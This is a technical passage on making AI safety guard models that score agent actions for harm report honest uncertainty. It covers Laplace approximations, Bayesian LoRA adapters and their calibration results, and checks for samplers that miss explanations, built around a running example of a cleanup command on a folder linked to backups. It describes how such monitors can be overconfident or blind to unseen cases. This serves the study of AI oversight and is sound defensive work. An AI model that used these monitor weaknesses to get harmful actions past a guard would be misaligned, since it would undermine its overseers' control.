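Suppose each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision $\lambda$, which means a variance of $1/\lambda$. Training with weight decay then ends near a peak of the posterior, at weights $\theta^*$. The slope at a peak is zero, so the log posterior nearby is roughly a downward parabola:

$$\log P(\theta\mid D)\approx\text{constant}-\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^{T}(F+\lambda I)(\theta-\theta^*).$$

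The Laplace approximation treats the log posterior as quadratic around $\theta^*$. The approximate posterior is therefore a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*$ with covariance $\Sigma=(F+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $F$ is the curvature of the total log loss on the training data.

In practice $F$ is usually the Fisher information, a curvature estimate that can't be negative. For a guard with a single harm logit, each training record adds $p(1-p)\,gg^{T}$ to $F$, where $p$ is the record's harm probability and $g$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights.

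In the earlier one-layer predictor, the weight $w$ counts only if the folder contains a link, and the other inputs can be reduced to a single base logit. In this example, 9 of the 500 recorded runs destroyed data and, as before, none of the folders contained a link. Training puts the base logit near −4, a harm probability of 0.018, and leaves $w$ at zero. Each record adds about 0.018 to the curvature of the base logit, or 8.8 in total, and nothing to the curvature of $w$. If the prior has a standard deviation of 4, $\lambda$ is 1/16, so the variance is 0.11 for the base logit and 16 for $w$.

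### What the variance does to a harm score

To make a prediction, the developer usually replaces the network with a linear approximation around $\theta^*$. The logit for a new action then follows a Gaussian whose mean is the trained logit $m$ and whose variance is $v=g^{T}\Sigma g$. The harm probability is the average of the sigmoid over this Gaussian, and the probit approximation gives it in one line:

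$$p\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}.$$

The trained network gives every folder a score of 0.018, with or without a link. For a folder without one, $v$ is 0.11 and the corrected score is 0.020. For a folder with one, $v$ is about 16, so $z$ is −1.48 and the score is 0.19. (Averaging the sigmoid directly gives 0.18.) A guard with a threshold of 0.05 allows the command on the folder without a link and blocks the command on the folder with one. A variance of 2.2 would have been enough to block it.

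The correction pulls scores towards 0.5 but never past it. With the same variance, a network score of 0.98 drops to 0.81. This is harmless at a threshold of 0.05, but it could matter to an operator who reserves an emergency shutdown for scores above 0.9.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, found the probit formula considerably worse than sampling logits from the Gaussian. They suspect this is because the formula leaves out correlations between the logits of different answers. A guard can avoid this by applying the formula to the difference between its "unsafe" and "safe" logits, using the variance of that difference.

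The prior precision remains to be chosen. One option is to maximize the evidence, which for $n$ weights is approximately

$$P(D)\approx P(D\mid\theta^*)\,P(\theta^*)\,(2\pi)^{n/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2},$$

the height of the peak times its width. This needs no held-out data, but it can't determine the prior for $w$. A wider prior for $w$ lowers the prior density at zero and widens the posterior by the same factor, so the evidence doesn't change. If all weights share one $\lambda$, as they often do, the variance for links depends on how large the other weights turned out to be. The score of 0.19 is therefore still partly an assumption about links.

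### What the smaller versions keep

The curvature matrix has one row and one column for every weight. Even the adapters that Yang and colleagues trained for LLaMA2-7B have about 6 million weights, so the full matrix would have 36 trillion entries and take up 144 terabytes at four bytes per entry. A matrix for all 7 billion of the model's weights would be more than a million times larger.

Restricting the approximation to the adapter captures uncertainty from fine-tuning but treats what the model learned in pretraining as certain. If the pretrained model misinterprets a command and the fine-tuning data never corrects it, the variance may not reflect the misunderstanding.

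The Kronecker-factored version (KFAC) goes further by treating layers as independent. Within each layer, it builds the curvature from two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. An adapter matrix of 8 by 4,096 has 32,768 weights, and its full curvature has more than a billion entries. The two factors together have 17 million, which is still as many as the frozen weight matrix has, so Yang and colleagues compress the larger factor as well. They also tried keeping only the diagonal, which treats every weight as independent, and found no consistent improvement in calibration, which suggests that the correlations within a layer matter.

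A last-layer approximation can use the full curvature matrix, because a single harm logit computed from 4,096 features has only 4,096 weights. It ignores uncertainty in the features. If the earlier layers give a folder with a link the same features as an ordinary folder, the approximation assigns both the same variance.

Linearized prediction over a whole adapter also adds computation at run time, because it requires a backward pass through the model for each test input (*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, 2025). A last-layer approximation needs only the features from the ordinary forward pass.

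### Distant inputs and distant modes

The variance is large when an action affects the logit through weights that the training data barely constrained, so a Laplace approximation can catch an input unlike anything in the records. *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues, 2021) extends an earlier proof about this for ReLU networks. Multiplying an input by ever larger factors makes an ordinary network's logit grow in proportion, and its confidence approaches certainty. With a last-layer Laplace approximation, the logit's standard deviation grows too, so the score levels off. For example, when the logit goes from −4 to −40 and the variance from 16 to 1,600, the uncorrected score falls to about $4\times10^{-18}$, but the corrected one is still 0.17.

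The proof is less reassuring for a guard built on a language model. Such models usually normalize the features before the last layer, so the features can't grow without limit. An unfamiliar text can at most produce an unusual combination of features, and it may produce an ordinary one.

The curvature at one peak also gives no information about other peaks. In the earlier example, the posterior has a mode at 0 holding 95% of the probability and a mode at 10 holding 5%, each with standard deviation 1. A Laplace approximation at 0 gives values above 8 a probability below $10^{-15}$. Moving the second mode to 100, or removing it, wouldn't change the fit. The Gaussian can cover another explanation of the data if a flat direction leads to it, as with $w$, but not if a region of high loss lies in between.

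Eschenhagen and colleagues fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to every member of a deep ensemble and averaged the resulting predictions. The ensemble supplies several modes, and each Gaussian adds the uncertainty around one of them. They trained image classifiers on ten kinds of object and tested them on photographs of house numbers. A single network had an average confidence of 77.5% on these photographs, and the probability that it ranked a random house number as less familiar than a random object was 0.917. The corresponding figures were 62.8% and 0.954 for an ensemble, 60.5% and 0.936 for one network with a Laplace approximation, and 52.3% and 0.962 for the ensemble with Laplace approximations. A single Laplace approximation lowered confidence about as much as the ensemble did but was worse at telling which images were unfamiliar.

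A mixture covers only the modes that its training runs reached. If its components are weighted equally, its proportions are as arbitrary as the ensemble's. The evidence formula could in principle give better proportions because it accounts for each mode's width.

### The first results on a language model

Yang and colleagues called their method Laplace-LoRA and tested it on LLaMA2-7B with six sets of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The table shows results on two of the sets after 5,000 training steps, with no held-out data for tuning.

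| Method | Commonsense (640 examples): accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Elementary science (4,957 examples): accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 67.4% | 0.312 | 3.15 | 78.7% | 0.161 | 0.99 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 68.0% | 0.247 | 2.46 | 79.3% | 0.133 | 0.87 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 67.4% | 0.228 | 0.98 | 78.7% | 0.158 | 0.97 |
| Laplace, all adapter weights | 67.3% | 0.021 | 0.60 | 78.9% | 0.064 | 0.65 |

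The commonsense questions have two options, so assigning each a probability of 50% gives a log loss of 0.69. Only the full version had a lower loss than that. On the largest set, with more than 9,000 examples, the ordinary adapter was already well calibrated and the gain was small.

When held-out data were available, temperature scaling, a simpler method, did nearly as well as Laplace-LoRA. On the commonsense set, it reduced the log loss from 2.75 to 0.68, compared with 0.66 for Laplace-LoRA. The stronger argument for Laplace-LoRA in 2023 was that it could use all the data for training.

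Yang and colleagues also took the adapters trained on elementary science and tested them on unfamiliar subjects. On health questions, ECE was 0.342 for one adapter, 0.310 for the ensemble and 0.179 for Laplace-LoRA. On law, Laplace-LoRA still had an ECE of 0.247 and answered only 37% of questions correctly. Its log loss was 1.74, worse than the 1.39 that uniform guessing would give.

### Later comparisons

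Mühlematter and colleagues compared Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble of eight adapters on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that a model must label positive or negative. Both methods used BERT, a small language model, and were tested only on data similar to their training data. The ensemble had 92.7% accuracy, a log loss of 0.208 and an ECE of 0.038, against 90.7%, 0.247 and 0.036 for Laplace-LoRA. The difference in ECE is within the variation between runs. The ensemble also made predictions more than ten times as fast.

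Mühlematter and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy as a trade-off for better calibration, but with two labels, differences in how the underlying adapters were trained seem a more likely cause. Averaging the probability over a Gaussian centered on a positive logit always gives a value above 0.5, so the approximation can't change the predicted label, except through sampling noise when the two labels are nearly tied.

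Variational adapters learn their uncertainty during fine-tuning by maximizing the ELBO. BLoB gives every entry of the adapter's $A$ matrix its own mean and variance. *BaLoRA* (2026) makes the noise on each weight proportional to the weight's size, and its average output equals that of an ordinary adapter. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) generates each adapter matrix from a 9-by-9 random matrix, and uses a small invertible network to give the random matrix a more flexible distribution than a Gaussian.

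Bayesian-LoRA took 1.2 times as long to train as an ordinary adapter and needed almost no extra memory, whereas an ensemble of three takes three times as long. Prediction with four samples took 2.8 times as long as with one adapter, compared with about 3 times for the ensemble and 4.4 times for Laplace-LoRA. Lin and colleagues did not report accuracy or calibration for the ensemble, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the extra training time improves its predictions. The next table covers the same two question sets, this time with held-out data.

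| Method | Commonsense: accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Elementary science: accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | 66.9% | 0.078 | 0.66 | 78.1% | 0.035 | 0.62 |
| BLoB | 69.1% | 0.094 | 0.63 | 81.5% | 0.038 | 0.50 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 70.9% | 0.049 | 0.79 | 81.6% | 0.057 | 0.49 |

Bayesian-LoRA was more accurate than Laplace-LoRA on all six sets and had lower log loss on four, but lower ECE on only two. On the commonsense set, it had the best ECE of the three methods but a worse log loss than guessing 50/50. This combination probably means it made a few very confident mistakes, which barely affect ECE but are unacceptable in a guard.

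Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which sets the target for a correct answer slightly below 1 and so reduces confidence by itself. Their Laplace-LoRA figures are identical to those published in 2023. Some of the difference may therefore come from the smoothing rather than the posterior.

They repeated the test on unfamiliar subjects, with these values of ECE:

| Method | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
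|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 0.342 | 0.384 | 0.352 | 0.342 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.164 | 0.161 | 0.227 | 0.174 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.145 | 0.128 | 0.239 | 0.176 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.111 | 0.204 | 0.165 | 0.129 |

Temperature scaling did about as well as Laplace-LoRA here, although it cannot recognize an unfamiliar question. Bayesian-LoRA was better on three of the four subjects. On law, its log loss of 1.42 was the lowest of any method but still slightly worse than uniform guessing.

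*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared Laplace-LoRA, ensembles and variational adapters in one framework on newer models. Some of the researchers had developed one of the variational methods, though not BLoB. The results below are for two sizes of the language model Qwen3 on hard school-science questions, with 1,119 training examples.

| Method | 0.6 billion weights: accuracy | ECE | Log loss | 1.7 billion weights: accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
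|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 60.1% | 0.363 | 3.96 | 78.0% | 0.200 | 1.97 |
| Temperature scaling | 60.1% | 0.084 | 1.06 | 78.0% | 0.064 | 0.66 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 62.3% | 0.245 | 2.53 | 78.9% | 0.147 | 1.42 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 58.3% | 0.057 | 1.03 | 77.1% | 0.183 | 0.74 |
| BLoB | 63.3% | 0.045 | 0.90 | 79.1% | 0.072 | 0.63 |

Laplace-LoRA was among the best calibrated methods on the smaller model but barely better calibrated than the plain adapter on the larger one. Its log loss stayed low there, which suggests it had become underconfident. The ensemble was slightly more accurate than a single adapter but remained badly overconfident.

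Samplawski and colleagues varied the number of training examples for an 8-billion-weight model from 160 to about 10,000. The Bayesian methods helped when there were few examples, and all methods gave similar results when there were many. They also tested shifted data by adding heavy noise to medical images. Ordinary adapters stayed confident even in their wrong answers. The variational and Laplace versions became less certain, but so did the temperature-scaled ones. They advise developers who only want a calibrated classifier to collect validation data and use temperature scaling.

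They also found that Laplace-LoRA's memory use at prediction time grew much faster with model size than any other method's. Yang and colleagues' figure of 1–5% extra memory was for training, so the two results don't conflict.

### Using the uncertainty to decide

No one seems to have published a test of a Laplace approximation or a Bayesian adapter on a guard model. In the closest experiment, which is about content moderation, Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024, *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*) had GPT-2 decide which comments to publish. Publishing a harmless comment earned 1 point, publishing a toxic one lost 0.5, and withholding a comment always earned 0.5, so publishing was the better choice when a comment had less than a one-in-three chance of being toxic. The model learned while making these decisions, over 100 batches of 32 comments.

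A greedy policy always took the action with the higher predicted reward. Thompson sampling instead drew one predictor from the posterior for each comment and acted as if that predictor were correct. Felicioni and colleagues measured regret, the average reward lost compared with the best possible policy. Thompson sampling with a last-layer Laplace approximation had the lowest regret on all four datasets, and again on one of them with a GPT-2 model twelve times as large. A diagonal approximation over all the weights beat the greedy policy on three datasets. The greedy policy sometimes kept making the same poor choices, such as withholding too many comments. Withholding a comment gives the same reward whether or not the comment is toxic, so the policy got no feedback showing that it was withholding too many.

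A guard has the same problem, because we never observe whether a blocked action would have been harmless. Thompson sampling would be a dangerous way to find out. In the folder example, 95% of draws from the posterior are harmless explanations, so the guard would allow the command 95% of the time, whereas a rule based on the average would block it. Random exploration is suitable when a moderator can reverse the mistakes. For a clean-up command, the guard could instead use the same posterior to choose which cases to try in a sandbox.

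These methods may be most useful for choosing which examples to label next. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly added the ten on which sampled predictors disagreed most. The variational adapters and the ensemble reached lower log loss than ordinary adapters, which picked examples by entropy. Laplace-LoRA did worse, probably because so few examples gave a poor estimate of the curvature. The same problem could affect guards, whose most dangerous categories may have only a handful of examples. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies a last-layer Laplace approximation to about 512 weights of a reward model to choose which pairs of replies people should compare.

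A model can also abstain from the questions it is least confident about. *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) tested this with a BERT model. Using a Laplace approximation over the last layer to choose which questions to skip made the remaining answers only slightly more accurate than using the trained model's own confidence.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested whether Laplace-LoRA helps when replies are selected for high reward, which can favor replies the reward model overrates. They fitted it to a reward model with 70 million weights and subtracted a penalty from each reward, proportional to either the reward's standard deviation or its variance. A chatbot wrote 12,500 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and the reward model picked the best from sets of up to 12,500. A larger reward model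 stood in for human judgement of quality. Without the penalty, quality began to fall when the reward model chose from very large sets. The penalty reduced this decline, and combining it with an ensemble worked better than the ensemble alone. The paper's conclusion claims the same benefit for reinforcement learning, but the paper reports results only for selecting replies.

A guard could make the equivalent correction by adding $k$ standard deviations to the harm logit. With $k=1$, the logit for the folder with a link rises from −4 to 0, which is a score of 0.5. Unlike averaging, this can push a score past 0.5. It works only on errors that come with a high variance, so it does not fix those caused by systematic mistakes in the training labels.

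## Check whether the sampler misses explanations

Suppose a sampler for the clean-up command draws explanations A, B and C in the right proportions but never draws D, the link to the backups. The average harm probability is then 0.016 instead of 0.060, so a guard with a threshold of 0.05 allows the command. The sampler's own draws don't reveal the error, and its effective sample size (ESS), a common diagnostic for samplers, is perfect.

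Chance can have the same effect, since even an exact sampler misses D in more than a third of batches of 20 draws. Drawing more samples makes a chance miss less likely, but it doesn't help if the sampler can't reach D at all.

### Lost explanations and wrong proportions

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, defines the missing mass as

$$M=\sum_j\max(p_j-q_j,\,0),$$

where $p_j$ is the posterior probability of mode $j$ and $q_j$ is the probability that the sampler gives it. In the folder example, each explanation is a mode of its own. If the sampler is right within each mode, the average harm probability can't be off by more than $M$.

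A sampler can lose this mass by never producing a mode (lost support) or by producing it too rarely (wrong weights). The table compares three samplers for the folder. The last is the faulty GFlowNet policy from earlier, which chose 0 as its first digit 99% of the time.

| Sampler | Lost support | Wrong weights | ESS | Average weight | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 0.060 |
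| Never draws D | 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 | 95 | 0.016 |
| Rarely draws C or D | 0 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 100 | 0.016 |

The two faulty samplers give the same harm probability. Each passes one of the two standard tests, ESS and the average weight, and fails the other.

### Why the effective sample size looks healthy

The importance weight of a draw $x$ is its reward divided by the sampler's probability of producing it, $w(x)=R(x)/q(x)$. For $n$ draws,

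$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is 1 if all the weights are equal and close to 0 if a few draws carry most of the weight. The sampler that never draws D gives A, B and C a weight of 95 each, so its ESS is 1. The sampler that rarely draws C or D gives A and B a weight of 86 but C and D a weight of 1,500, and its ESS drops to 0.34. Even this signal requires enough draws, because most batches of 32 contain neither C nor D and therefore have an ESS of 1.

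Xu proves that ESS can't measure lost support. If the sampler covers only part of the posterior, and its log-probability there is within $\delta$ of the correct value for that part, its ESS is at least $e^{-4\delta}$. For $\delta=0.01$, this bound is 0.96, whether the sampler has lost 5% of the posterior or 95%.

To demonstrate this, Xu took a mixture of eight Gaussians in 16 dimensions and used one of the eight as the sampler. It missed 87% of the probability, but its ESS was about 0.99. Networks trained with reverse KL failed similarly, covering two of the eight Gaussians and missing 78% to 87% of the probability, with an ESS between 0.91 and 0.97.

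*Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in normalizing flows, invertible networks that turn simple noise into samples. On a two-dimensional target with four modes, a flow covered only two modes and 52% of a reference sample, with an ESS of 0.978. The researchers had trained it with forward KL, which in theory covers every mode. But the training samples came from a search that started from the flow's own output, so the missing modes never entered the training data.

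They also tested two lattice models from physics, with 36 and 64 variables. Each had two modes, the smaller holding about 13% of the probability. Three methods that don't search for modes separately lost one of the two modes in all 18 runs, and in three of those runs they lost the larger one. The highest-ESS method of the three scored 0.91 to 0.98. A method that does search separately recovered both modes, but its ESS was 0.84 to 0.96. Choosing the sampler with the highest ESS would therefore have selected one that had lost a mode.

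### What the normalizing constant can and can't reveal

The average importance weight estimates the normalizing constant $Z$, which is the total reward of all explanations. If the sampler has lost some modes, the average converges to the total reward of the explanations it can still produce, which is 95 in the folder example. A developer who knows from another source that $Z$ is 100 can calculate that the sampler misses 5% of the total reward.

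This comparison doesn't detect modes sampled in the wrong proportions. A mode with total reward $R_j$ contributes $q_j\times R_j/q_j=R_j$ to the average, so $q_j$ cancels as long as it isn't zero. The faulty policy draws C fifteen times too rarely, but each draw counts fifteen times as much. Xu built samplers that reached every mode in the wrong proportions, with up to 64% of the probability misallocated. Comparing normalizing constants produced an estimate of zero missing mass for all of them. ESS did fall, to 0.14 in the worst case for missing mass.

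Using both tests closes some of the gap, but the comparison still needs an independent estimate of $Z$. If the reference method also misses D, it will return 95 and the two figures will agree. The $Z$ that a GFlowNet learns can't serve as the reference either, because a policy that never draws D has zero loss on its own draws at $Z=95$. Xu adds that reference estimates tend to be too low when computation is limited, which makes it look as if the sampler has missed nothing.

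### A check that looks for the modes itself

Retraining a sampler to include a lost mode is expensive. Detecting the loss takes only one point inside the mode and an estimate of the mode's size. Xu's check uses this difference:

1. Start an optimizer from many random points and let each run climb to a peak of the posterior, using gradients first and curvature for the final steps.
2. Fit a Gaussian at each peak, as a Laplace approximation does, and use its height and width to estimate that mode's share of the probability.
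3. Draw from the trained sampler, assign each draw to the nearest peak, and compare the sampler's shares with the estimated ones.

The second step is crude, but its errors partly cancel. If the Gaussian fit overstates every mode by the same factor, the shares stay the same.

Xu tested the check on three 16-dimensional targets with known answers. For comparison, Xu estimated $Z$ with sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of samples in stages from a distribution that is easy to sample to the target. The table gives the average error in the estimated missing mass and the compute required, as a share of the sampler's training compute.

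| Target | Modes | Error of the check | Cost | Error of the reference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 8 | 0.018 | 2.7% | 0.015 | 70% |
| Many-well | 32 | 0.0014 | 2.7% | 0.008 | 282% |
| Many-well, rotated and stretched | 32 | 0.0008 | 2.7% | 0.111 | 282% |

These runs used 256 starting points. With 1,024, the error on the Gaussian mixture fell to 0.0001 at a cost of 10.4%.

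The check also works for samplers whose probabilities we cannot compute, for which ESS is undefined. Xu trained two such samplers with the same architecture on the many-well target, changing only how training limited large gradients. One sampler reached only one of the 32 modes and the other reached all 32 in the wrong proportions, but both had a missing mass of about 0.56. For each sampler, the check's estimate was within 0.006 of the true missing mass on average.

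A second test estimates whether the search is complete by comparing the modes found from all the starting points with those found from a quarter of them. The developer accepts the result only if the number of modes and their total mass both grew by less than 10%, and if modes that only one run reached hold less than 5% of the mass. Of 60 configurations, 16 passed the test, and 15 of those were accurate to within 0.01. The test also rejected many accurate results, which wastes computation but doesn't reduce safety. Xu chose the thresholds by judgement and doesn't claim that they apply to other problems.

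The test can miss a mode that is hard to reach. If each starting point has probability $\alpha$ of leading to a mode, $R$ starting points all miss it with probability $(1-\alpha)^R$. For $\alpha=0.001$ and $R=1{,}024$, that is 36%. Such a mode can still hold a lot of probability, as Xu found on a model of 13 atoms with roughly 1,500 stable arrangements. At higher temperatures, where several arrangements share the probability, 500 starting points found modes holding only 3% to 4% of the estimated probability.

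The check needs gradients and curvature, so it doesn't transfer directly to explanations made of text or graphs. For example, there is no gradient to follow between "temporary files" and "a link to the backups". It wouldn't suit a posterior over a language model's weights either, because the computation it needs grows with the number of dimensions. Xu estimates that it would need as much computation as training at around 700 dimensions, and the adapters in the Laplace experiments had about 6 million weights.

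### No finite search can certify coverage

Xu also proves that no method of this kind can guarantee that nothing is missing. If an algorithm measures the posterior's height, slope and curvature at $N$ points with finite precision, adding a new mode far from all of these points changes the measurements too little to register. The algorithm therefore returns the same answer, even though the new mode can hold almost all of the probability.

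The problem is easier to see with discrete explanations, because the reward of one explanation need not constrain the reward of another. Thirty yes-or-no choices produce more than a billion possible explanations, so a search that evaluates a million of them provides no direct information about the other 99.9%.

Xu's proof allows any posterior, but a guard knows its own prior and can use it to put a limited bound on what the sampler has missed. If the explanations found so far hold all but a share $u$ of the prior, and no explanation can have a likelihood above $L$, the remaining ones have a total reward (prior times likelihood) of at most $uL$. For the folder, A, B and C have a total reward of 0.0095 and leave a quarter of the prior unexamined. With $L=1$, that quarter could hold up to 96% of the posterior. Even if the developer could show that no explanation has a higher likelihood than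 A's 0.024, the unexamined quarter could still hold up to 39%. The bound is useful only when the search has covered nearly all of the prior, which a broad prior over written explanations rules out.

### How closely trained GFlowNets match their targets

GFlowNets sample discrete objects, and much of the evidence on them concerns objects given the wrong weight. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (Shen, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) identifies oversampling of low-reward objects as the main practical difficulty. An untrained policy spreads its probability widely, so training has to remove probability from an enormous number of low-reward objects.

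One study compared the mean reward of a GFlowNet's samples with the target's mean reward, on tasks where the target's mean could be calculated. On DNA sequences of eight letters, a GFlowNet trained with trajectory balance reached 98.0% of the correct mean after drawing 800,000 samples, more than twelve for each of the 65,536 possible sequences. On sequences of ten letters, it reached only 78.3%.

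Shen and colleagues tried three changes: replaying high-reward objects more often, making the policy depend on the state each action leads to, and directing flow through parts that successful objects share. On a molecule design task, together they cut the training needed to match the mean from 45,840 rounds to 5,570. On the ten-letter sequences, replay alone raised the figure to 80.2%, but all three together lowered it to 73%.

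Oversampling improbable explanations can raise or lower a guard's estimate of the harm probability. If one draw in five were a random pick from the folder's four explanations, the average would rise to nearly 0.10. But in a large space, most random explanations are probably harmless nonsense, and oversampling them would reduce the share of dangerous ones in the sample.

A correct mean reward is weak evidence that a sampler is accurate, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. With the folder's rewards of 60, 25, 10 and 5, an exact sampler has a mean reward of 43.5. The sampler that never draws D has a higher mean, 45.5, even though it misses an explanation. Rank correlation, another common measure, measures only whether more probable objects have higher rewards. A sampler that gave the four explanations probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would have a perfect rank correlation, although the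 correct probabilities are 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05.

da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, analyse how a single local error spreads. Suppose a GFlowNet is correct except that $\delta$ extra units flow into one branch. If the correct total flow is $F$ and the explanations in that branch have a combined posterior probability of $\pi_{\text{branch}}$, the total variation distance from the posterior is at least

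$$\frac{\delta}{F+\delta}\,(1-\pi_{\text{branch}}).$$

For the folder, sending ten extra units into the branch that starts with 0 causes an error of at least 0.014. Sending them into the branch that starts with 1 causes an error of at least 0.077, because that branch should be rare. The usual detailed balance loss doesn't account for this difference because it weights every step of a trajectory equally. When da Silva and colleagues instead weighted each step according to how many finished objects can be reached from it, training converged faster on two of four tasks and about equally fast on the others.

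Other errors come from the network's architecture, as when the graph network in the earlier example couldn't tell two arrows apart. Common graph networks can represent any distribution over trees built one edge at a time, but not every distribution over graphs. Da Silva and colleagues solved this problem in their tests by giving the policy a description of the graph each action would produce. A guard that samples causal graphs may need the same change.

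### A measure of fit that is cheap enough to use

The UK AI Security Institute lists goodness of fit, meaning how closely a trained sampler matches its target, as an unsolved problem. The best candidate for GFlowNets is a measure by da Silva and colleagues called flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS). It takes a small set of finished objects and computes the sampler's probability of producing each one. If an object can be built in many orders, it estimates this probability from orders sampled with the backward policy. It then rescales the probabilities and the rewards to each sum to one within the set, and takes the total variation distance between them as the error. FCS is the average error over many such sets.

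On tasks small enough to compute the true distance, FCS had a rank correlation with it of 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and was up to a thousand times faster. FCS also showed that two GFlowNet variants that scored well on other measures sampled objects in the wrong proportions. In this experiment, the variants were trained without the constraint that the flow into a finished object must equal its reward, and they found many more high-reward objects than ordinary trajectory balance did. A popular accuracy score based on mean reward gave both variants 100%, but gave the ordinary GFlowNet, which was close to the correct distribution, 94% on one task and 81% on another.

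In theory, an FCS of zero proves a perfect match if every possible set could be selected. But da Silva and colleagues take the sets from batches of trajectories sampled from a fixed policy. If that policy never draws D, every set contains only A, B and C, and the sampler that misses D still gets an FCS of zero. A set of just A and D would give an error of 0.077. A guard's developer should therefore add explanations from other sources to the sets.

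### Remedies for lost modes

A sampler can recover a lost mode only if training includes examples from it. Local search looks for such examples near objects the sampler has already produced. In a GFlowNet, local search removes the last few pieces of a finished object, rebuilds it, and keeps the new version if it scores better. This can find an explanation that differs from a known one in a few details, but it rarely finds one that is very different.

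*Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) trains a second GFlowNet, the teacher, to produce objects on which the first has a high loss. The teacher's reward weights the squared error twenty times as heavily when the first GFlowNet samples an object too rarely, and it also favours objects with high rewards. Unlike a replay buffer, the teacher can propose new objects if they resemble others with a high loss.

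On a four-dimensional grid with 1,296 modes, the teacher raised the number of modes found from 17 to 247, but the distance between the sampled and target distributions barely changed, from 1.635 to 1.634 in the paper's units. Judged by mode count alone, the sampler would have seemed much better, even though it still missed four fifths of the modes. On an easier two-dimensional grid, the teacher raised the count from 734 to 2,453 and nearly halved the distance.

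The teacher also worked well on a 32-dimensional many-well target. Researchers assess such tests with two bounds on the log evidence. The ELBO is below it by the reverse KL divergence, and the EUBO is above it by the forward KL divergence, with both divergences measured here over whole trajectories. Without the teacher, the reverse divergence was 3.6 nats and the forward divergence was 263 nats. The teacher reduced them to 1.2 and 1.1 nats. Computing the EUBO requires exact samples from the target, so it is available only on test problems.

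The advantage didn't last in a larger test by Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025), a team that included two of the teacher's developers. Their paper, *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers*, studied networks that turn noise into samples through many small random steps. Their method first runs MCMC to collect samples, then trains the network on a mixture of those and its own. In the second round, the method steers MCMC towards regions the network has rarely sampled. It also resets the network's weights to remove bias from the early samples. The table shows results on a many-well target with 128 dimensions, where a smaller gap between EUBO and ELBO is better.

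| Method | ELBO | EUBO | Gap | Evaluations of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 643 | 1,160 | 516 | 100 million |
| Trajectory balance | 637 | 1,423 | 786 | 100 million |
| Trajectory balance with local search | 573 | 738 | 165 | 290 million |
| Trajectory balance with gradients and extra noise | 612 | 705 | 93 | 240 million |
| Adaptive teacher with gradients | 463 | 740 | 277 | 370 million |
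| MCMC search | 614 | 685 | 70 | 20 million |

The researchers attribute the teacher's poor result to instability, since its target keeps changing as the first network learns. MCMC search had the smallest gap and used the fewest evaluations, which matters for a guard if each evaluation requires a language model. However, the reverse-KL sampler would have ranked first on the ELBO alone. A posterior with a gap of 70 nats is still far from accurate.

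Another remedy is the reweighted forward-KL objective of Wang and colleagues. On a mixture of 40 Gaussians in two dimensions, it reduced the Wasserstein distance (how far probability has to move to match the target) to 1.43, compared with 2.52 for the best competing method. But with 120 Gaussians, the total variation distance was still 0.30, thirty times the folder's margin of 0.01. On a cluster of 55 particles, the distance between the sampled and correct energy distributions was 0.98 out of 1. The weights apply to the sampler's own past draws, so they can strengthen a mode it has sampled once but can't add one it has never sampled.

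The separate search by Feng and colleagues scatters samples with noise, moves each one downhill to a nearby mode, and then spreads it around that mode. On the two-dimensional target with four modes, the search raised coverage from 52% to 100% while ESS stayed at about 0.98. On the lattices, the estimated weight of the smaller mode was within 0.006 of the reference value of about 0.126. A version that relied on the training loss alone, even with an extra accuracy term, still lost a mode in every lattice run.

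### A procedure for written explanations and graphs

None of these experiments used explanations written in sentences, so a guard's developer has to adapt the methods. The first step is to build test problems small enough to enumerate. With twelve yes-or-no choices, there are 4,096 possible explanations, and a computer can calculate the exact posterior over them. The developer can then measure both parts of the missing mass directly and check whether the architecture can represent the posterior. Adding choices one at a time shows how quickly the error grows. Failing these tests is informative, but passing them is only weak evidence about how the sampler performs on spaces too large to enumerate.

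In larger spaces, developers can test the sampler with planted explanations. They set up test servers where they know the truth, such as a folder that links to backups, and write down the correct explanation. They then compute the sampler's probability of producing that explanation and compare it with the explanation's reward. They don't need to know $Z$, because they can compare the ratio of two explanations' probabilities with the ratio of their rewards. For example, D should be one twelfth as probable as A, but the faulty policy makes it about 1/210 as probable, which is 17 times too rare. In free text, the same explanation can be worded many ways, so developers should add up the probabilities of those wordings or group the sampler's draws by meaning.

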